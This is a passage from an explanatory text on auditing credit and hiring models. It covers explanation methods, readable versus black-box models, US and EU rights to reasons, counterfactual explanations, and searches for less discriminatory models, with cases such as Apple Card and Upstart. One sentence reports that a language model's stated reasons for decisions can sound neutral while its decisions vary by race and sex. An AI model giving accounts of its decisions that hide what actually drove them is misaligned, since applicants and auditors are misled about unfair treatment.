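When two inputs carry the same information, the way their contribution is divided between them is arbitrary. Suppose the bank also records how long each person has been a customer, and this figure almost always equals years at address. A model could put all of the 0.2 weight on years at address, split it evenly or move it all to the other input, and its scores would barely change. But the contribution of years at address would be 0.20, 0.10 or zero. Permutation importance has a similar problem, because shuffling one of the two columns has little effect while the model can rely on the other. Auditors can avoid both problems by treating closely related inputs as one and reporting their joint contribution.

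Milder correlations matter too. Fast Forward Labs warns in *FairML* (2017) that an input can have indirect effects through related inputs even when the variance inflation factor, the usual check for overlap, is low. Friedler tests for direct influence by replacing an input with random noise, and for indirect influence by removing the input along with the information about it that remains in the other inputs.

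This distinction matters most for protected characteristics. In the COMPAS comparison, shuffling race doesn't change either model's predictions, because neither model used it. A company could truthfully report that race had zero importance while relying on inputs closely related to race.

Shuffling can also create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. Because the training data contains no such people, the model's predictions for them are close to guesses. Partial dependence has the same weakness.

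Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The logistic regression gives men 1.54 times the odds of reoffending, which looks substantial, but shuffling sex leaves the error rate about the same. Shuffling moves few people across the 50% line that separates the two predictions, and it corrects about as many errors as it causes. Both results are right, because the weight describes how sex changes the estimated odds, while the shuffle measures its effect on the number of mistakes. Fleming and Bruce discuss two further criticisms of these methods, that explanations are not robust and that they can depart from what the model does (low fidelity). The audit plan should specify the explanation method in advance, for the same reason that it specifies the fairness measure.

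None of these methods shows that an input causes the outcome. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Interpretability* imagines a model that predicts a car's top speed from its color, its number of doors and whether it is a convertible. The model does well on green two-door convertibles and relies on all three inputs, but painting a car green would not make it faster. Mistaking a predictor for a cause can be dangerous in medicine. Rich Caruana, one of Tan's co-authors, worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and one of them learned that asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to discharge would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to stay.

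A company can also build a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent, so auditors should always compare an explanation with the decisions themselves.

### Should important decisions use only readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that companies and courts should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, argues that black boxes should not be used in such decisions unless absolutely necessary, and that they probably never are. It says black boxes are popular because most people never try to build a readable alternative, and that the field's habits come from low-stakes work such as online advertising, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

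Rudin's other arguments concern decisions that go wrong. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on this work, describes a Mr. Rodríguez, who lost a chance of parole because of an erroneous COMPAS score. Someone who can see how each answer affects a score has a much better chance of catching such a mistake. Rudin and colleagues also note that a judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant received for age can't sensibly adjust the score for something outside the database, such as a new drug treatment program. Rudin adds, in slides for a consumer finance conference, that explaining a black box gives it "unnecessary authority".

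The other side accepts black boxes if analysts explain them. Fleming, in *Ethical Data Science*, attributes much of the field's progress to complex models, and believes that partial dependence plots and Shapley values can recover much of what people lose by giving up linear models. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter, makes the related argument that people often turn to machine learning because they can't solve a problem with simple rules. Its examples are medical diagnosis, speech recognition and translation, and Fleming's are similar.

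Those examples are weak support for using a black box in lending, since many of them involve images, sound or text, while a loan file is a table with a few dozen meaningful columns. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, and says that for data of this kind the difference in performance between complex and simple models is often insignificant once analysts have prepared the inputs well.

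The evidence mostly supports that weaker claim, but not the idea that a gap never exists. On the COMPAS data, the random forest gained 0.3 points, and Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which complicated tools predicted reoffending no better than very simple rules. *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* compared the best black box with the best readable model across many datasets. The black box did better on most of them, but usually by a small margin and by a large one on only a few. More recently, the Franklin model explained nearly three times as much of the variation in costs as Medicare's existing payment formula, so the gap can't be assumed to be small. That formula may not be the best possible readable model, though, so the comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

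Even a small gap in accuracy can matter to a company. If a black box raised the bank's accuracy by one point, it would make 20 more correct decisions among the 2,000 applicants. If half of those were defaults avoided and half were good loans gained, the bank would gain 5,000, using the earlier figures of a 400 loss per default and a 100 gain per repaid loan. That is about 8% of its result of 65,000. Rudin's critics reasonably argue that a lender should not give this up lightly. But the same point of accuracy might come from better data, such as rent payments, without making the model harder to read.

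A readable model can also be unfair. The bank's linear score is easy to read, yet years at address accounts for 43% of the gap. Readability makes an unfair rule easier to find, but someone still has to check for one. A logistic regression with 200 overlapping inputs is very hard to read, because each weight depends on which of the other inputs the analyst included.

The sensible default for a lender or employer is to build the best readable model it can before considering a black box, then compare the two on the same held-out records, group by group. If the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, there is little reason to accept a model that is harder to explain. If the difference is larger, the company should have to show who benefits from the extra accuracy, since a model that is two points more accurate overall could still refuse more creditworthy people in group B.

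## Explaining a decision to the person affected

Someone the bank has refused needs to know why, whether the bank had the facts right, what would change the decision, and whom to ask for a review. Knowing that years at address accounts for 43% of the gap between the groups helps the auditors but is of little use to that person.

An applicant needs a few facts about their own case, in plain words and soon enough to act on them, while an auditor studying a rule across thousands of cases needs the formula, the data and everybody's results. American and European law each entitle the applicant to some of the facts they need.

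| Applicant's question | United States, refused loan | European Union, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The lender must give its main reasons | The company must explain, on request, how it used the person's data |
| Were the facts right? | The credit bureau must supply a free copy of its report and look into disputes | The company must supply the data and correct mistakes |
| What would change the decision? | No duty to answer | A court may accept this as the explanation |
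| Whom can I ask? | The lender must give its name and address, but need not reconsider | The company must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to explain refusals. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives short residence in the area, a recent change of job and excessive debt as examples of reasons a refused applicant would benefit from knowing. Congress wanted people to be able to correct mistakes and improve their credit. It also expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to give reasons.

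Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to announce its decision. The lender must state its specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or a score below the minimum. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details that matter for statistical models:

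- The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.
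- If an applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
- The factors that lowered a credit bureau's score do not replace the lender's own reasons.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex models. It concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand its own method is no defense. The CFPB withdrew the circular in a Federal Register notice on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample refusal forms and a 2024 circular on scores for job applicants. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed all three as withdrawn in April 2026.

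The withdrawal did not change the rule itself. The CFPB complained in general terms that much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes, but it found no specific fault with these three circulars and said that withdrawal was not necessarily final. The 2022 circular based its conclusion on the statute, the regulation and the commentary, none of which makes an exception for complicated models. A lender that can't say why its model refused someone therefore still breaks the rule. The CFPB has said that it is cutting back enforcement, but applicants can sue for themselves.

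The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people, requires lenders to tell applicants, in a second notice, if a bureau's report contributed to the refusal. The sample notice in the federal regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, includes the applicant's right to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. Applicants need both notices because the lender's reasons could accurately describe a decision based on a file that mistakenly includes someone else's unpaid debt.

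### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which could not explain the refusal.

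In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its model, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had thought that CK, the person scored, should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, the ranges within which different answers earned the same value, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year. An auditor would want much the same information.

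The court also dealt with trade secrets, the usual ground for refusing to explain a decision. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied access in such cases.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA extended it to companies that only supply a score. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the score counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. But the right might not apply if the bank's loan officers really did reconsider every refusal.

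Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that a company makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even with a person involved, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 may already be in force, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and a European lender would be prudent to assume that it is.

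### From a score to a list of reasons

Suppose the bank turns its model into a scorecard with four inputs and refuses an applicant who scores 60. To produce reasons, it compares the applicant's points for each input with an average and ranks the inputs by how far the applicant falls short. Under the commentary on Regulation B, this can be the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. In the five-score version of the loan example, the people who only just passed scored 80, and the average for all 2,000 applicants is 70.

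| Input | Applicant | Just accepted | Points lost | All applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Repayment record | 20 | 26 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| Existing debt | 13 | 21 | 8 | 12 | −1 |
| Years at address | 7 | 9 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

If the bank lists two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who only just pass gives existing debt and repayment record, while comparing them with the full pool gives years at address and income. The two letters share no reasons, although the person, the model and the score are the same, and either letter would be lawful. The reasons differ because, in this example, people who only just pass are mostly tenants who move often but owe little, while the full pool includes many homeowners who have large mortgages and have lived at the same address for a long time.

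The first letter would lead the applicant to pay down debt, and the second would lead them to stay put. Comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed is usually more helpful, because the applicant wants to know what separates their application from an approved one. The bank should choose the comparison before it sends any letters and use it for everyone. Comparing applicants with the maximum points for each input would be a poor choice, since the inputs worth the most points would be listed first for nearly everyone.

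The bank then turns each input into a sentence, which can introduce errors. If the scorecard counts total debt, "your debt is too high for your income" is wrong, because the model never compared the two. Regulation B does not let a lender choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. Blank answers can also lead to misleading explanations. If an applicant leaves length of employment blank, the bank codes it as "unknown", and the applicant could lose points for that. A lender that had enough information to decide may not give missing information as its reason, but "length of employment" would mislead someone who has held the same job for ten years. The bank would do better to ask for the answer before scoring the application.

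For a black-box model, the bank can use Shapley values instead of points, again comparing the applicant with people who just passed. The 2022 circular warned that such methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. One check is to take a sample of refused applicants, change the input named as the main reason to its comparison value, and see whether the score rises more than when the other inputs are changed in the same way.

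When a language model decides on applications and writes out its own reasons, the reasons can sound neutral even when the decisions vary with race and sex, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. A lender that copied these reasons into its letters to applicants could not show that they described the factors the model actually used.

### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the applicant's file that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have been approved with $3,000 less debt". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the idea in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find a similar explanation sufficient, one that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

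The refused applicant is 10 points short of the threshold of 70. Suppose an applicant gains one point for every $300 less debt, $1,000 more yearly income, or extra half a year at the same address. This applicant would have passed with $3,000 less debt, $10,000 more income, five more years at the address, or $1,500 less debt and $5,000 more income. All four explanations are true, so the bank has to choose which to send. It should normally send the one that is easiest for the applicant to act on, and perhaps a second in case the first is out of reach.

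Some counterfactuals are accurate but useless because the applicant cannot make the change, such as becoming older or undoing a payment missed two years ago. Other changes interfere with one another, as when someone moves to a cheaper home to pay off debt and so resets their years at address. The advice can also become outdated, because the lender may change its model or raise its threshold while the applicant is saving. A lender that gives a target should therefore say how long it will honor that target. And if an input predicts repayment without affecting it, applicants may learn to improve their scores without becoming better able to repay.

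Counterfactuals also help some groups more than others. Of the 80 people the bank wrongly refuses in group A, 60 have a score of 60, which is 10 points short. Of the 150 in group B, 75 have a score of 20, and no realistic change would make up the 50 points they lack. Advice on how to qualify would therefore be practical for 75% of the people wrongly refused in group A but 50% in group B. An auditor can calculate these shares from the same scores used to calculate the error rates.

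### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, with the bank making the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that he had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Customer service staff could not explain the gap. The state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

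The department ran a regression, which compares outcomes while holding other characteristics constant, on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics, and no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

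The department published neither the estimates nor a full list of the characteristics it held constant, so outsiders can't judge how precise the finding is. Holding characteristics constant also hides any inequality that arises through them. If women have shorter credit histories because lenders used to put accounts in their husbands' names, comparing people with equal histories won't show the resulting disadvantage. The department did acknowledge that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

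The department criticized the bank's transparency and customer service. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals but not credit limits, so people with surprisingly low limits received no reasons. They also had to wait six months to appeal. The department blamed a rushed launch and thought that a better appeals policy would have made customers feel more fairly treated. The bank evidently had the reasons all along, since it could give them to the department. After the complaints became public, the bank dropped the six-month wait and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

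### Are job applicants' scores consumer reports?

American employers have no general federal duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes duties on employers who act on a *consumer report*, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Lawyers for two job applicants are now trying to get these rules applied to automated hiring scores.

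Eightfold AI sells software that employers use to assess job applicants. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* allege that the company scraped personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the company allegedly labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person read their applications. The plaintiffs argue that the resulting "Match Score" is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). They say that nobody told them about the report, asked for their permission or let them dispute it before they were rejected, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026).

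Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The outcome may depend on how much the software adds to candidates' information. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool that merely organizes job titles and dates is safer than one that infers a candidate's qualities. The plaintiffs have lost a useful source of support because the CFPB withdrew its 2024 circular, which had held that candidate scores can be consumer reports. In early October 2026, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* described the plaintiffs' theory as still being tested.

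If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get a chance to see and correct the information a vendor holds about them. This would help someone whose file lists the wrong employer more than someone labeled an introvert, because there is no record to check that label against. A win would not require an employer to say what would have changed the decision.

### What explanations achieve

People can often correct a decision when they can see the data behind it. The New York report cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study which found that 5% of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. Four in five participants who disputed an error got some change to their report. The study's staff had helped them look for mistakes, though, and without that help fewer people would probably have noticed or complained.

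The evidence on advice about what to change is weaker. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs began inviting some refused applicants to follow steps toward approval, such as paying down debt and clearing overdue balances. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The department reported that almost a third were on track for approval within weeks. There was no comparison group, so some of these people might have qualified anyway. A lender could test whether the advice helps by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either the usual reasons or reasons with a target to meet, then comparing how many in each group later qualify and repay.

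Explanations can also make a decision seem fairer without improving it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan decisions in an invented scenario. Explanations made participants think they had been informed more fairly, and a chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. The study measured perceptions, not whether anyone got a wrong decision reversed.

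An unfair rule can have a clear explanation. "Length of residence" would be a true and lawful reason for many of the bank's refusals, but applicants would not learn from the letter that this input adds little accuracy and widens the gap between groups. The New York report gives another example. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans, rarely tell credit bureaus when a borrower repays, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. A borrower who repaid every payday loan could receive a letter that correctly cites a lack of credit history.

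No applicant can tell from a single letter that a reason is more common in one group's refusals, but the bank can see this by comparing all its letters. Suppose "length of residence" is the main reason in 30 of the 200 refusals in group A (15%) and 200 of the 500 in group B (40%). The auditors would then know to examine that input, even if they had never inspected the model. The bank should therefore keep the reasons it sends, together with the comparison and the model version that produced them.

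## Changing the model and testing again

The bank's audit found a 15-point gap in wrong refusals and an impact ratio of 0.625, both outside its limits. Its written plan requires it to look for a rule that narrows the gap and to apply that rule to everyone. The bank can change six things, listed here in the order they are usually worth trying.

| Change | Effect on the measures | Cost | Legal risk in the US |
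|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the label or the data | Can shift every measure, including the base rates | Staff time, new records | Low |
| Drop or replace an input | Usually narrows the gap somewhat | Often a little accuracy | Low |
| Add information | Can narrow the gap and improve accuracy | Buying or collecting data | Low, unless the new input is a proxy |
| Retrain with a fairness constraint | Narrows the chosen gap, may widen others | Some accuracy | Disputed |
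| Move the threshold | Changes acceptances in every group | Profit, or good customers | Low if common to all, high if separate by group |
| Change the decision process | Narrows gaps that the model did not cause | Staff time | Low if the same for everyone |

The first three changes improve the information behind each decision, so they can help the bank as well as the applicants. Constraints and thresholds mostly change who bears the errors. Changing the process comes last only if the audit traced the gap to the model. Loan officers' adjustments caused 0.5 points of the 0.6-point gap in the bank's interest rates, so limiting those adjustments should come first in that case.

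*Labels and data.* If late payment is more common in group B, recording late payers as repaid would bring the groups' base rates closer together. For Impact-Pro, changing the label from cost to illness while keeping the same inputs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

*Inputs.* Years at address accounts for 43% of the gap in the bank's raw scores, but removing it would probably close less of the gap than that, because the refitted model would give more weight to related inputs. Replacing an input can keep more of its predictive value than removing it. The lender Upstart used to group colleges by their students' average admission test scores. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one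 racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model now treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

*New information.* Suppose the bank obtains rent records for the applicants who score 60. In group B, 80 of the 125 have paid their rent reliably, and 68 of those 80 would repay a loan. In group A, 50 of the 100 have paid reliably, and 43 of those 50 would repay. Both subgroups' repayment rates are above the bank's break-even rate of 80%, so the bank accepts them. Wrong refusals fall from 25% to 13.7% in group B and from 10% to 4.6% in group A. The gap narrows from 15 points to 9, and the bank's result rises from 65,000 to 68,500.

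*Fairness constraints.* A fairness constraint adds a penalty to the prediction error that model fitting normally minimizes. The penalty grows with the gap between groups, and analysts adjust how heavily it counts. In a related method, adversarial debiasing, a second model analyzes disparities in the first model's predictions and supplies feedback to reduce them. These methods generally need each person's group during training but not when scoring a new applicant. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many lenders avoid them for fear that any use of group data in building a model is disparate treatment. The researchers consider that fear overstated, but the lenders they interviewed had no clear approval from regulators.

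Lowering the threshold to 60 for everyone would still leave a 10-point gap. Lowering it for group B alone would cut the gap to 2.5 points and cost the bank less. But the bank would then accept an applicant from group B who scores 60 and refuse one from group A with the same score, which may count as disparate treatment. Regulation B makes an exception for special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but that exception has been narrower since July 2026.

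The ban on using group membership can favor different groups in different cases. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found signs that its algorithm systematically benefited Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected the error but broken fair lending law.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Models that are almost equally accurate can treat groups very differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. The bank's model makes 360 wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants. Another model could make 360 mistakes about different people and wrongly refuse far fewer of them from group B. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can therefore almost certainly find a model with less disparity than its present one, although the least discriminatory model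 is hard to find. A search might go like this:

1. Divide the records into three sets, for training, searching and a final test. The last set should come from a later period if possible.
2. Decide how much performance the company will give up.
3. Train many models, varying the inputs, the random sample of records and the *hyperparameters* (settings that analysts choose before training).
4. Plot each model's performance against its impact ratio on the search records, and discard those that lose too much performance.
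5. Take the few with the best ratios and compare them on the final test records.

Suppose the bank will give up one point of accuracy. It trains 200 models and shortlists two.

| | Accuracy, search records | Impact ratio, search records | Accuracy, final test | Impact ratio, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 82.0% | 0.63 | 82.1% | 0.63 |
| Candidate 1 | 81.8% | 0.74 | 80.9% | 0.66 |
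| Candidate 2 | 81.5% | 0.70 | 81.4% | 0.69 |

Candidate 1 looks better on the search records, but most of its gain disappears on new ones, and it loses more accuracy than the bank allows. The bank should choose candidate 2.

Gains shrink because picking the best result from many models favors models whose measurements were raised by chance. Suppose all 200 models had a true ratio of 0.625, and chance moved each measurement independently by about 0.02. The highest measurement would probably be about 0.68, but adopting that model would not improve the true ratio. The final test avoids this problem only if the bank uses it on a few models, since picking the best of all 200 on it would again favor lucky measurements.

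The bank then repeats the rest of the audit, because a new model can create new problems. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax would reject an alternative model that created a significant disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or was meaningfully less accurate at predicting risk for another group.

The bank also needs a reason to stop training new models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of training one more model with the value of its likely improvement. If a model costs $50 to train and the bank values each point off the gap at $5,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The bank can't know the expected gain, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit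 on it from the models trained so far. The limit holds with high probability, and a company could show it to a court.

In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. These tests only repeated one training procedure, so a bank that has exhausted the gains from retraining may still find larger ones by changing the model's inputs or label.

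### Limits of the concept

The size of the gains depends on the data. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) trained 10,000 versions of each of several models on the Adult and German Credit datasets. They repeatedly drew up to 100 versions at random, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and measured its gap on another.

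On the Adult dataset, the gap fell by 4.5 points for decision trees, with no significant change in performance. It fell by 1.7 points for logistic regression, with some loss of performance. For random forests, it fell by a point or less, and performance improved slightly. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, no reduction was significant.

Their procedure also often missed the best model. With random forests refitted on random samples of Adult, the version it chose had the smallest gap on the second set of records only 37% of the time. On German Credit, it chose the version with the smallest gap less than 2% of the time with any model. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues advise against penalizing the company for that.

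Laufer and colleagues mainly object to defining an alternative model by its measured results alone. For example, a rule could accept past borrowers only if they are on a list of those who repaid, and accept all of this year's applicants. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no disparity on the new ones, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court has to ask how well a proposed model can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, which involves judgment about matters such as the model's complexity.

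Suppose two models looked identical before launch and the bank picked one at random. If the other later turns out to have less disparity, the bank has a good reason to switch, but its original choice wasn't necessarily careless.

Laufer and colleagues are less sympathetic to two defenses that companies might raise. One is that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. In the loan example, equal selection rates would require at least 200 wrong decisions, because the groups' base rates differ by 20 points. Accuracy could still be as high as 90%, above the bank's 82%. Equal selection rates therefore don't rule out better accuracy, but reaching 90% would require knowing almost exactly who will repay.

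The other defense is that the search is too hard. Finding the best model can be computationally impractical, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about its population could efficiently find one as close to the best as it likes. Real companies lack that information, so the proof supports a duty to search less strongly than the experiments do.

### What lenders do in practice

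Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about fair lending work at American financial institutions. Most of those who described a search for a fairer model said their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few firms trained thousands of models and took the fairest one within 1% to 2% of the original's performance. Others accepted no loss in performance, and one participant recalled modelers objecting to a change in the sixth decimal place.

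Some participants thought this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before rebuilding it. If a firm can tolerate that loss from neglect, it is hard to see why it would not accept a smaller one to reduce a disparity.

Many lenders also kept group data from the people who built the models. One engineer said modelers were told to change a model without seeing the results that had counted against it. Another bank gave its modelers an automatic tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, so that they couldn't work out applicants' race from repeated runs.

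A successful search doesn't guarantee a change, because fair lending teams only advise the business executives who decide. Participants said regulators' examinations motivated them more than lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so some of these programs may have shrunk since.

### The Upstart monitorship

Relman Colfax's investigation of Upstart, agreed in 2020, lasted until 2024. Its monitors searched for alternative models because the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold they had set for starting a search. They varied the model's inputs and hyperparameters and reported on two alternatives, Models 2 and 4.

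| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | 0.90 or more |
| Monitors' view | Probably acceptable | Not recommended |

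Upstart and the monitors disagreed about how much performance a lender has to give up. The monitors tested Upstart's model on five portions of its data and found that chance could easily move its average error by 10 points. They reasoned that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty, so an alternative model within 10 points served its business equally well. Upstart instead tested its model and the alternative on the same portions and measured the difference between them.

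Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, because luck that affects both models cancels out. The monitors' method also has the odd consequence that a lender with less test data faces a looser standard. The monitors calculated that with 15 portions the margin would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just fit within it.

But the monitors had evidence that a measurable loss of accuracy can be too small to matter to the business. In a separate experiment, they compared a simpler version of Upstart's model with a less discriminatory alternative. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on records from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The monitors had used later records to choose which inputs to remove, so this test was not fully independent. The profit estimates are also uncertain because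 they assume that Upstart's predictions were exactly right, while the monitors found that the model overpredicted defaults.

Upstart updated its model before the monitors finished, so the monitors never formally recommended Model 2. Upstart adopted nearly all their other proposals, including the 0.90 trigger, but reserved adversarial debiasing, its newest search method, mainly for ratios below 0.80 because of the cost. It rejected the monitors' standard for performance. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that demands exactly equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because the original model was built to score best on that measure.

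No regulator or court has settled the question with a number. Model 2 would probably fail the stricter test that the Office of Legal Counsel proposed for employers in 2026, which would require an alternative to be just as effective and no more costly. A lender can avoid much of the argument by deciding before the search how much money it would give up to narrow the gap, and by using the same tolerance it applies when its models deteriorate for other reasons.

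### Levelling down

A company can improve its audit results by making people worse off. The bank could equalize its wrong refusal rates at 25% by refusing 120 more creditworthy people from group A. Equal opportunity would then hold, but nobody in group B would gain and the bank would lose 12,000. Closing a gap this way is called *levelling down*.

A related objection is that constraints can hurt the people they are meant to help. To equalize its selection rates at 80%, the bank would lend to 300 more people from group B, of whom 190 would default. Those who defaulted might lose their savings and their access to credit. Corbett-Davies and Goel's criticism of equal error rates, described earlier, is based partly on such harms.

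Both objections apply to strict equality on a single measure, but a company can choose a different aim. Wilms and Heitz also consider aims such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, or bringing every group up to a minimum. Under the first aim, the 120 extra refusals would achieve nothing, because group B's acceptance rate among creditworthy people would stay at 75%. Using the rent records would raise that rate to 86%, and group A's from 90% to 95%.

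A company can also check whether the extra loans benefit the borrowers. Relman Colfax found that Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model, so its gains did not come from ignoring borrowers' ability to repay. Model 4 missed more future defaulters, which counted against it.

Making one group worse off is sometimes justified. If loan officers had been approving group A applicants who failed the bank's rules, stopping this would be right even if no one in group B gained a loan. When places are limited, accepting one person means refusing another. Auditors should therefore report how many people in each group gain and lose from a change, and ask for a reason wherever a group only loses.

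### When a vendor controls the model

A company that buys a scoring tool usually can't change its label, inputs or training, but it can adjust the scores afterwards. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments in *Fairness Theatre*. They used records from a college in Ontario, Canada, where a vendor's platform predicts which new students will complete their programs so that advisors can help the rest. The researchers could not experiment on the real system, so they built a similar model and treated it as if they couldn't change it. They applied each adjustment to the scores of 42,138 students.

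Two corrections widened the gap in predicted success between domestic and international students. Both were implemented on the assumption that the smallest group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. When the researchers changed both methods to help the group with the lower rate, one narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6 and the other had no effect.

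Other corrections also changed almost nothing. One altered no predictions when applied to gender or residency, and only 23 when applied to age. The method that came closest to equal rates of predicted success did so by levelling down, cutting the share of successful international students it correctly identified from 98% to 50%. It would have flagged about half of all students for help, far more than advisors could handle.

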